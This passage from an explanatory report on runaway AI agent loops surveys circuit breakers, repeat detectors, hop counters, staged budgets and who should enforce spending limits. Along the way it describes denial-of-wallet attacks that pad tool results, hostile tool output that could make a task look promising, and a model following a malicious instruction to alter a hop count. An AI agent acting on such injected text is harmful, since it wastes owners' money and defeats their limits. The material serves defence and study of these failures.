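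If the host has a good budget, a server without one may do no harm. A limit in the server also wouldn't stop a malicious operator, who could remove it. The audit therefore shows that hosts can't rely on tool servers to limit resource use, but not how many agents are unprotected. To learn that, researchers would have to examine the hosts, including their settings in actual use.

The objection is much weaker when a tool runs its own agent, because the host can't count that agent's turns. If the server's operator pays for those turns, a budget in the host won't protect the operator.

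## Circuit breakers and loop detection

A turn limit applies to every run, including those that are going well. A circuit breaker reacts to what happens during a run, so in principle it could stop a loop on its fifth pass but let a 500-file migration continue. Whether it does depends on its trigger, and the usual trigger in ordinary software misses most agent loops.

### Circuit breakers in ordinary software

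Programmers use circuit breakers where one program calls another over a network. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern. Suppose an online shop asks a payment service to approve each order, and the service stops responding. Every order then waits until it times out, and the waiting orders can tie up the shop's servers until the whole shop goes down.

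A breaker between the two programs prevents this by switching between three states:

- Closed: calls go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after a set number of failures, such as five, the breaker rejects every call immediately without contacting the payment service.
- Half-open: after a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

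In the article's sample code, one successful call resets the failure count to zero. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead counts failures within a given period. *HiveMind* (2026), which schedules model requests for many agents at once, uses a failure rate. By default, its breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, and ten seconds later it sends one trial request.

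When a model provider has an outage, a breaker like this keeps a large group of agents from flooding the provider with retries. It helps less when an agent's search tool is broken. The breaker protects the tool, but the agent still gets an error for each blocked search and may need another model call to decide what to do next.

### What has to change for agents

Many runaway loops would not trip an ordinary circuit breaker, because it counts failures and no call fails. When the shop agents Claudius and Seymour Cash chatted all night about eternal transcendence, each successful model call would have reset the breaker's count to zero. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) similarly argues that breakers work for temporary infrastructure faults but can't distinguish a timeout from problems such as a badly chosen tool or out-of-date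 context.

A breaker for agents therefore needs to trip based on the whole run, such as its repetition or total cost. It should then block every service call from that run and any subagents it has started, without affecting other runs, whereas an ordinary breaker blocks all calls to one failing service.

The half-open state also works poorly for looping agents. Waiting gives a payment service time to recover, but a looping agent that waits ten seconds resumes with the same context and the same instructions. Its trial call succeeds, the breaker closes and the loop continues. Something about the run has to change before the agent resumes. For example, the owner might repair a tool or remove one of two conflicting instructions.

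*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for whole economies of agents, triggered by signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. Responses would range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after an analysis of what went wrong.

### Repeated calls

The simplest sign of a loop is a repeated tool call. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a loop detector in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. The host turns each tool call's name and inputs into a short code, called a fingerprint, and keeps the last 20. If a fingerprint appears three times, the host skips the call and warns the agent to try something else. If the agent makes the same call again, the host pauses and asks the user whether to allow it.

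Here is the rule applied to an agent that is fixing a program.

| Call | Action | Times in window | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 1 | Runs them, and three fail |
| 2 | Edit the login code | 1 | Makes the edit |
| 3 | Run the tests | 2 | Runs them, and one fails |
| 4 | Make a different edit | 1 | Makes the edit |
| 5 | Run the tests | 3 | Skips the call and warns the agent |

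The agent was making good progress when the host blocked the test run that might have confirmed the fix. A user who is present can allow the next attempt, but an unattended agent would be stuck.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, avoid this false alarm by comparing results as well:

step t is a repeat if (call, result) at t = (call, result) at some earlier step

The test results in the table differed, so none of the steps is a repeat. A rule like this would still flag an agent that correctly keeps checking whether a server has restarted.

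Both rules miss an agent that rewords its search slightly on every pass. OpenDev's also misses long cycles. If an agent goes round a cycle of k different calls, a window of W calls contains m copies of one of them only when

(m − 1) × k + 1 ≤ W

With m at 3 and W at 20, the detector catches cycles of up to nine calls, so an agent that repeats the same ten calls in order never triggers it.

Successful runs often contain repeats, so a breaker shouldn't end a run at the first repeat. Across six models that Chen, Singh and colleagues tested, an average of 40.5% of runs with a repeat succeeded, compared with 66.6% of runs without one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of the runs with a repeat succeeded.

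Blocking repeated calls may not save much. In one experiment, a blocker refused repeated calls from the small model Qwen3-8B and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker. Token use per task rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900. The host can block a tool call only after the owner has paid for the model call that requested it.

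Warnings work better in some systems. In *RADAgent* (2026), which runs a genetic-sequencing pipeline with an open model, the host responds to repeated calls by prompting the model to write a summary. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the loop continued in the other two until it reached the call limit.

The host should keep its record of past calls outside the model's context. On the tasks Chen, Singh and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% when the host summarised older messages. In a separate test, they removed only the latest call and its result from the history, and the chance that the model would immediately repeat that call rose from 3.3% to 48.8%.

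They then trained the model to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the action it had repeated. This cut the share of runs with repeats from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15 to 4.7, with almost no change in the success rate. Training like this can make loops rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that a run will end.

### Alternation between two agents

A detector that checks each agent separately can miss a loop between two agents. In the refund example, the general agent hands a case to the refunds agent, which hands it back. If every handoff starts a new run with an empty record, neither agent's record shows any repetition. The detector needs a shared record of handoffs, labelled by case. It could then open the breaker when a case has gone back and forth between the same two agents three times.

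That rule would also stop a legitimate case in which the customer supplies missing documents one at a time. It would miss a loop of three agents, because the case never goes straight back to the agent that sent it.

Alternation is an even weaker sign of a loop in conversations, because agents such as a writer and a reviewer are supposed to take turns. The host has to compare what they produce. If the latest draft is identical to the drafts from two and four rounds ago, the agents may be repeatedly making and undoing the same edit. This check would have missed the loop between Claudius and Cash, because they kept rewording their farewells.

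### No change of state

Another approach is to check whether anything outside the conversation has changed, regardless of what the agents say. The host in *Bounded Autonomy*, the defence by Chen, Lyu and colleagues, compares recent calls, their results and verified changes to business records, such as orders. If enough calls go by without progress, it suspends the run.

A detector that uses this measure can mistake research for a lack of progress. An agent may read forty files before it writes the first line of a report, and a strict detector would stop it before then. The detector can also miss a useless loop that keeps changing things. The DN42 agent's retries created new servers, and one of the scripts that the agent Ash left running kept writing the current time to a file.

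The host therefore has to check for changes that matter to the task, but these are hard to define for open-ended work. It could use a second language model to judge this, but that model can also run out of resources.

### Growth and total cost

An attack that pads tool results makes the context grow unusually fast. Zhang and colleagues measure growth as the input tokens of one call minus those of the call before. In the middle of their three settings, the breaker opens if

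growth > 10,000 tokens, or growth > 3 × the first call's input and growth > 2,000 tokens

The second condition catches padding in runs that start with a short context, and the 2,000-token minimum keeps trivial changes from triggering it. An honest agent that opens a 125,000-token research paper would trip this breaker immediately, but a loop that adds 1,000 tokens per pass, like the 50-call run priced earlier, would not trip it even after 500 passes.

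Total cost is the most general signal, since every loop that uses paid model calls adds to it. But cost doesn't show whether the work is useful, so a cost breaker may stop a large migration when only a few files remain. It can also miss a slow loop. The relay between Ash and Flux cost roughly $3 over nine days by the earlier estimate, so it would not have tripped a $10 breaker, and one that reset its total each day would probably never have opened.

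### Counters that travel with a message

These detectors need a record of the whole loop. When an advertising agency runs the writer agent and its client runs the reviewer agent, neither host has that record. A hop counter doesn't need it because the count travels with the message.

The best-known hop limit is the "time to live" field in internet packets, which can hold a number up to 255. The original design treated the number as seconds, but every router had to subtract at least one, so in practice it became a count of routers. A router that discards an expired packet normally notifies the sender.

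The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls, has a similar field in each request called Max-Forwards, usually set to 70. Each server that forwards the request subtracts one, and a server that receives it at zero returns the error "Too Many Hops". A SIP server can also forward one request to several places, for instance to ring a desk phone and a mobile together. If every server sent out two copies, one request could become 2^70 after 70 hops. The protocol's designers later added a separate limit, Max-Breadth, on parallel branches. Agents that delegate would also need a limit on parallel branches in addition to a hop limit.

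Email uses a label instead of a number. RFC 3834, an internet standard from 2004, recommends that automatic replies carry an Auto-Submitted label and that programs don't automatically answer messages marked as automatic. A program that sends holiday notices can therefore reply to a person's message but not to another holiday notice. This rule would end an exchange of thank-you messages between agents after one reply. It would also prevent the writer and reviewer agents from working together by email, because all their messages are automatic.

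The closest precedent is loop detection in AWS Lambda, a service that runs a customer's code whenever a specified event occurs. If the code reacts to a message by sending another message to the same queue, it can trigger itself forever. In July 2023, AWS began stopping such loops after 16 calls (AWS, 2023). It attaches a header to each event that identifies the function and records how many times the same chain of events has run it. The protection is on by default, and AWS extended it to all its commercial regions in August 2026 (AWS, 2026).

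Lambda's counter can stop legitimate work too. A function that processes one page of a long list and then queues the next page for itself would stop after 16 pages, so AWS lets customers turn off the protection for a function that is meant to repeat. Only AWS services that support the feature add the count to their events, so the counter can miss a loop that passes through anything else.

Keeping the count is much harder between agents with different owners. A router reduces the count on the same packet it forwards, but an agent may read an email on Monday, save a note about it, and use that note to write a new email on Thursday. Its host has to work out that the first email led to the second and copy the count across. The host must do this rather than the model, which could leave the count out or follow a malicious instruction to change it. The owners also have to agree on a starting value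 and on what counts as a hop, and whatever carries the messages must preserve the count.

The exchange still ends if only one host reduces the count, such as when the agency's host subtracts one each time and the client's host just copies the number. Digital signatures could reveal that somebody had altered a count, but they couldn't stop a host from presenting an old conversation as a new one.

### Four checks on one host

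Zhang and colleagues published a defence in September 2026 that combines four checks. The host runs them before it returns a tool result to the model, and it stops calling the model if any check fails. The researchers tested three settings.

| Check | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
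| Growth between calls, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Tool turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The researchers applied the checks to recordings of 41 of their own denial-of-wallet attacks, and each setting stopped all 41. A recorded attack can't react to a defence, so they also built seven artificial runs. Most were designed to stay below the growth limit, and the other checks stopped those. The host stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions before the next model call. The other two ended earlier because the provider rejected their oversized requests.

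Without the growth check, the host stopped five of the six kinds of attack two to four turns later, after they had used 4 to 15 times as many resources. The check triggered in only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, both of which had started with unusually short contexts.

A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, also stopped all six kinds of attack and caused no false alarms in the same 1,050 runs. It acted later, after an average of 26.1% of the attack had got through, compared with 5.1% for a slightly adjusted version of the growth check. An owner who can tolerate that difference may not need the more complicated check.

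More seriously, the depth check interrupted all 60 of the long, legitimate workflows that Zhang and colleagues ran. These workflows, such as debugging and project planning, had 8 to 12 steps, but the moderate setting allows only five tool turns in a row, so the check interrupted each one at turn six.

They then changed the depth check to apply only when the context was also growing abnormally. The new version interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four checks together still stopped all 41 attacks. But the researchers had used these same 60 workflows to design the new rule, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on others. A long loop whose context grows little also no longer triggers the depth check, so the limits on tokens, total calls and cost have to stop it.

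The $0.10 cost limit still interrupted 7 of the 60 workflows. Zhang and colleagues later tried a budget that rises in stages as the host verifies progress.

The settings are very low for commercial agents in late 2026. An average request from Peter Steinberger's coding agents was nearly four times the moderate limit for one turn, and even an ordinary OpenClaw request could exceed it. The tests support the method, but owners would have to choose their own thresholds and measure the false alarms again.

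### Why the breaker acts one call late

Like Anthropic's spending limit, a breaker based on reported cost can't stop the call that takes spending over the limit, because the provider reports token use only after the call. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial runs, a call with long output took the total to $0.105, over the $0.10 limit. When they switched off the growth check, another run reached $0.127.

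The possible excess is larger when calls are expensive or several are in progress at once:

maximum spending = limit + calls in progress × cost of the most expensive call

A breaker also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as renting the DN42 agent's duplicate servers.

A host can avoid the excess by reserving the most tokens a call could use before making it, as in the slogan specification. But it will then refuse some calls that would have fit within the budget. Suppose 30,000 tokens remain, and the next call has 15,000 input tokens and a reply limit of 16,000. The host has to refuse the call because it could use 31,000 tokens, even if the model would have answered in 200.

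### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues built *Bounded Autonomy*, published in November 2026, around such reservations. Before a task starts, the host divides it into fixed subtasks and records their dependencies. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones. When it finishes a subtask, the host relies on the company's own records, not the agent's statement, to confirm that the work is complete, for example that a booking has changed. The next subtask begins with a short factual summary, so padding from an earlier tool result doesn't carry over.

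Each subtask gets a single token allowance, which the host estimates from normal runs:

allowance = 1.02 × the larger of (high-end use in normal runs, reservation for the first call)

Every model call goes through a gateway, a program that controls access to models and tools. The gateway reserves the maximum tokens the call could use, sends the request, records the actual use, and returns the unused tokens to the allowance. Other calls, including those from other agents, can't use the reserved tokens, so total use stays within the cap as long as the token counts are accurate and the provider enforces the maximum reply length.

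If a subtask exhausts its allowance or the detector finds a loop, the host suspends the subtask. The host may then try to resume it from verified records, using the recovery reserve described earlier. The reserve is 10% of the task's total budget, and the whole task gets at most three recovery attempts.

The researchers compared the system with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the other protections. They used 127 test tasks, mostly in customer service for airlines, shops, telecoms and banks. The table gives average tokens per task for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

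| Condition | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Padding added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence had almost no downside when there was no attack, and it was most effective against a single huge tool result. Results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar, and the defence cut the largest attack from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. With 127 tasks, differences of three or five points are only four to six tasks and could be chance. Under heavy padding, however, task completion fell 14 points, from 57% without the defence to 43% with it, which is a real loss of about 18 tasks.

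The recovery reserve helped even more against padding and large tool results than against the false timeouts. Across all levels of the padding attack, the protected agent completed 58% of its tasks with the recovery reserve and 21% without it. For large tool results, the figures were 64% and 23%.

*Bounded Autonomy* also requires somebody to define the subtasks in advance and write a test for whether each one is complete. This is practical for refunds and flight changes, where a database shows whether the agent has done the job. No database records whether a slogan is good enough, so the host would have to rely on the reviewer's verdict or ask the owner.

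## Who should hold the budget and when it should stop work

A budget is hard if something other than the agent enforces it. The argument that every run needs one has four premises:

1. The agent chooses the next step but doesn't reliably take the total cost into account.
2. No general test separates useless continuation from useful continuation.
3. A program can enforce a count without judging what the agent is doing.
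4. Stopping some useful work costs less than letting a run continue without limit.

### Whether agents keep track of cost

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong et al., 2026) gave agents a price list and a budget for each task. Searching local documents cost 18 units, reading one cost 22, and using a deep research tool cost 260. Ordinary search was enough for 72 of the 304 tasks, but Claude Sonnet still went over budget on 74% of those 72 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99%.

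GPT-5.4 spent too little. It never used the deep research tool on the 115 tasks that required it, and on 45 of them it gave up for lack of evidence. Raising its budget from below the cost of deep research to above it had almost no effect on its choices. The share of runs in which it took the more expensive route rose only from 0% to 3%. Each agent had one attempt per task and the prices were artificial, so the exact percentages may not apply to real bills.

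Agents also underestimate how much more they will need. For *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task, such as fixing software and managing a warehouse. They replayed each run turn by turn, told the model how much it had used, and asked it to estimate how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates for every model on every kind of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

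Showing agents their remaining budget helps. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a short note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions.

| Note with remaining budget | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Cost per question |
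|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

With the note, the agent matched the accuracy of an agent with ten times the budget, at 31% lower cost. But it spent 31% more than an agent with the same ten-call limit and no note. The agent followed the note's instruction to make the best use of its resources. That is good for research quality but does little to prevent runaway loops, and Liu and colleagues kept a hard stop that ended the run when either tool's calls ran out.

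Agents can exceed their budgets even when the host reports the cost. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 mini exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks despite explicit cost feedback.

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at judging when more work is worth the resources. Even a model that never wasted resources couldn't prevent every loop, because in the retry loops that Hou and colleagues found, each retry is started by the host's own code, not the model.

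### Whether anyone can recognise useless work

Turing's argument rules out a general test for whether a run will end, and the loop detectors described earlier each missed some loops or interrupted some useful work. Narrower tests are possible. For example, an airline's records show whether an agent has changed a booking.

The model's own judgment can also help the host decide when to stop. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't subtract the tokens needed to ask the model on every turn.

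That is a good tradeoff for many owners, but it can't replace a budget. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the alarm in only 62 of its 169 failed runs, so the other 107 would have continued to the end. An attacker who controls a tool's results could also make a hopeless task look promising.

Training can improve this judgement. A small model's accuracy at predicting whether it would solve a box-pushing puzzle rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples. But trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score on a different kind of task, so an owner can't assume the skill will carry over to new work.

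### Counting without judging

A host can stop a run after 50 model calls by counting them, without reading the run's content, so text on a hostile web page can't persuade it to allow more. This holds if the count covers the whole loop and parallel agents can't use the same calls in the budget twice.

Spending is harder to track than the number of calls, because the host has to reserve enough money for a reply before it knows how long the reply will be. Khan built a budget library whose default method reserves four to six times what calls cost, so it may refuse calls that the owner could afford. More exact token counting brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds about one to two seconds per call. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

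Although the program doesn't judge the work, whoever sets the budget has to decide in advance how much the work is worth, such as 50 cents for a slogan. That person usually knows less about the task than the agent will after ten minutes.

### What it costs to stop useful work

Zhang and colleagues compared two budgets on 24 workflows with Mistral Small 4. The fixed budget was $0.10. The staged budget also started at $0.10 but rose to $0.13 after the host had verified seven of ten milestones, and to $0.16 after all ten. The host checked each milestone itself, so the agent couldn't get more money just by reporting progress.

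| | Fixed budget | Staged budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 | 22 |
| Runs stopped by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Runs ended by tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Most the agent could be allowed | $0.10 | $0.16 |
| Average cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The fixed budget stopped nine runs, all of which had passed nine of the ten milestones. The owner would have paid about ten cents for each of these runs and received nothing. The staged budget allowed nine more tasks to finish for 32 cents more in total.

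The trial doesn't show that staging helped, because the staged budget also allowed more spending. A flat budget of $0.16 might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The order of the runs also mattered, as eight of the nine stops came when the fixed budget ran first. Fixed-budget runs took 42.7% of their input from the cache when they went second, compared with 14.7% when they went first, so the same work cost less when they went second. It is safer to conclude that a budget barely above the normal cost of a task will stop a lot of nearly finished work.

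Tighter limits did less harm in an experiment in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026). One agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another tested it and asked for revisions. With up to six rounds and no token limit, the pair used an average of 34,606 tokens per problem and solved 60.0%. With three rounds, a limit of 50,000 tokens and regular reminders of the budget, they used a tenth as many tokens (3,461) and solved 52.9%. That was five fewer problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

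The average under the limits was far below 50,000 tokens, so the round limit and the reminders probably caused most of the reduction in token use. A few very long runs seem to account for much of the reduction, since the standard deviation without limits was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average.

Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on what happens to the interrupted work. Let p be the chance that a run is still useful when it reaches its budget, V the value the owner loses by stopping a useful run, and W the money a useless run would go on to waste. Stopping is the better choice if

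p × V < (1 − p) × W

Suppose nine out of ten runs that reach the budget are still useful, and the tenth would waste another $400. If the host saves the agent's progress, stopping a useful run might cost the owner $20 in delay. Stopping every run at the budget then loses an average of $18 per run and saves an average of $40. If stopping a useful run instead destroys $100 of work, the average loss is $90, which is more than the saving, and the owner should raise the budget or find a way to save progress.

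W can be very large. Ye and Tan repeat a second-hand story about an unnamed team whose two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, resulting in a $47,000 bill. That is more than twenty times the largest loss a user reported in Khan's catalogue. If the agents spent at a steady rate, a $1,000 budget would have stopped them in about six hours.

A run without a budget eventually hits some other limit, such as the account's monthly spending cap, and then every other agent on the account stops as well. The owner is therefore usually choosing between setting a limit for one run and relying on whatever limit already exists, which affects everyone on the account.

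The premise is weakest when the interruption itself causes damage, such as when an agent has charged a customer but not yet made the booking. A host can reduce this risk by setting aside some money to finish or undo such steps. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the defence by Chen and colleagues, the host never repeats an action that succeeded before an interruption or retries one whose outcome it can't establish.

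Together, the premises justify a hard budget for any unattended run that uses paid or shared resources. They don't justify setting it low, and they allow the owner, or a check that the agent can't influence, to extend it.

### A budget gives attackers something to exhaust

A hard budget limits how much money an attack can cost the owner, but it also lets an attacker stop the service by using up the budget. In the DoW-Bench tests by Zhang and colleagues, 51 of the 69 attacked runs with a known price cost more than $0.10. A $0.10 budget would have prevented the spending above that amount, but it would also have stopped the agent in all 51 runs.

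A tight budget makes such an outage easier to cause. If a task normally costs nine cents and its budget is ten, an attacker has to waste only one cent. A 50-cent budget would withstand most small attacks, but in the worst case it would let an attacker waste five times as much as the ten-cent budget would.

A budget for each run still protects the overall budget. Suppose a company has $500 a month for its customer service agent. About 610 attacked runs would use it up at the average cost in DoW-Bench, $0.82 per run. With a limit of $0.10 per run, the attacker would need 5,000 runs. A limit for each customer would also keep one attacker from using up everyone else's share.

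A separate token reserve can help an attacked agent finish its task. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a reserve let agents complete 59% to 81% of interrupted subtasks, depending on the attack, using no more than 39% of the reserved tokens.

### Who can hold the budget

Six parts of a system could hold or enforce a budget, and they differ in the information they have and the calls they can block.

| Holder | Information available | What it can stop | Main gap |
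|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task, plus any costs the host reports | Its own next step | Hostile text or poor judgement can defeat the limit |
| Framework | Calls made through its own functions | Loops that its counters cover | Developers can disable or bypass it |
| Host | Task state, tool results and model usage | The next call by any agent it runs | Work inside outside tools or on other hosts |
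| Gateway | All calls that pass through it, from any host | Any of those calls | Often no information about progress |
| Model provider | Exact use of its own models | Further calls on the account | Charges from tools and other providers |
| Protocol | Fields that messages carry | Nothing by itself | Every host has to obey the fields |

Ye and Tan use the term "soft enforcement" for a budget that the agent merely reads. Such a budget can improve the agent's choices, as the BrowseComp results show, but the agent shouldn't be able to change the limit.

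The argument for having the framework hold the budget is that developers don't reliably set limits themselves. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave out the limits that frameworks offer, misuse them or put them outside the loop. A default limit protects a developer who never thought about loops, but it may not cover the loop that repeats. Frameworks also don't always offer the right kind of limit. In early 2026, Ye and Tan compared eight of them, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight could limit repetition, but Ye and Tan reported that none had a built-in money budget or a rule for dividing one among agents. Khan's catalogue includes 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken.

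Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should hold the budget because only the host brings together the state of the task, the authorised budget and the decision to call the model again. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit also hold the host responsible, and added that their toolkit doesn't put tool results back into the context. Mistral, Groq, LangChain and LlamaIndex were still reviewing similar reports when the study came out.

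The maintainers' position fits MCP's July 2026 revision, in which each request stands alone and the host assembles the conversation. But it is less useful to an owner whose host has no budget, because it assigns responsibility but doesn't require anyone to act.

A gateway is the better place for limits that span several hosts. If it holds the only credentials for the models, as in *Bounded Autonomy*, an agent can't bypass it by calling them directly. The gateway can add up spending across providers, but the host must label each call with its run. Without those labels, the gateway can cap the total but can't be used to identify which agent is looping.

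The provider's cap is the hardest to bypass because a mistake in the owner's code can't disable it. Khan recommends Amazon's Bedrock service for customers who need a cap on one account, because it can cut off access when spending passes a threshold. The cap can't divide a session's budget among several agents or count spending with other providers.

The host should hold the budget for each run, because it can stop the run cleanly and report what remains unfinished. A gateway or provider cap should sit above that budget, set high enough that it takes effect only when the host has failed. The framework's default is for hosts whose developers set no limit.

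### Contracts for delegated budgets

An agent that delegates also has to divide its budget. Ye and Tan propose formal contracts for this, in which each piece of work comes with

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I and O describe the input and the required output. S lists the tools and skills the agent may use. R limits resources such as tokens, searches and money, and T limits time. Φ defines success, and Ψ lists the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

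The most useful part for preventing runaway delegation is a conservation rule. If an agent with budget B gives its subagents budgets b₁, b₂ and so on, then

b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B

Suppose an editor agent has 100,000 tokens and keeps 15,000 in reserve. It can give its writer and fact-checker at most 85,000 between them, and anything the writer passes to another agent comes out of the writer's share. The whole tree of agents can use no more than 100,000 tokens however deep it grows, whereas with separate turn limits the total work allowed multiplies at every level. When an agent finishes early, its unused tokens go back to a shared pool.

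Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, using a researcher agent, an analyst agent and a report-writing agent. The budgets they assigned never exceeded the total. But in one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Unless the system reserves tokens before each call, an agent can exceed its budget under this rule, as it can with a cost breaker.

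A developer could also break the rule by accidentally giving two subagents the same budget. Khan's library, written in the Rust programming language, makes this mistake impossible within one program. Code can split the budget or hand it over but not copy it, and the compiler rejects a program that tries to use the budget after giving it away. Khan's locked Python counter also stayed within budget, so the library's advantage is that it protects against careless code. Few developers can use it yet, because none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

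### Agents with different owners

The conservation rule assumes that one party owns the original budget. If an advertising agency runs the writer and its client runs the reviewer, they have no shared budget to divide. Neither host has a record of the whole exchange. Even if both companies use the same model provider, the provider receives two unrelated sets of calls on two accounts.

Separate budgets still work better here than one might expect, because a conversation between two agents needs both of them. If the agency has budget A and spends a per round, and the client has budget B and spends b, the exchange lasts at most

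rounds = the smaller of A/a and B/b

Suppose the agency sets a $5 budget and spends 10 cents per round, while the client sets a $100 budget and spends 5 cents. The agency's host stops after 50 rounds, when the client has spent only $2.50. One careful owner can protect both sides if its budget covers the whole correspondence and doesn't restart with each message.

This protection fails if the other side can keep sending messages for almost nothing. A malicious client could replace its reviewer with a script that sends the same objection forever, so the agency can't rely on the client running out of money. A group of three agents is also riskier, because two of them can continue after the third has stopped.

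The two companies could set a maximum number of rounds in their ordinary business contract and agree on who pays if the work ends unfinished. Ye and Tan's contracts could express such terms, but a single orchestrator assigned every budget in their delegation experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how two owners would settle a dispute over the number of rounds.

Each owner must also decide what its host sends when the budget runs out. An ordinary message saying that the agent has stopped could prompt a reply, and answering it would restart the exchange. It is safer for the host to send one notice to a person at the other company and then ignore further messages in that conversation until somebody approves more money.
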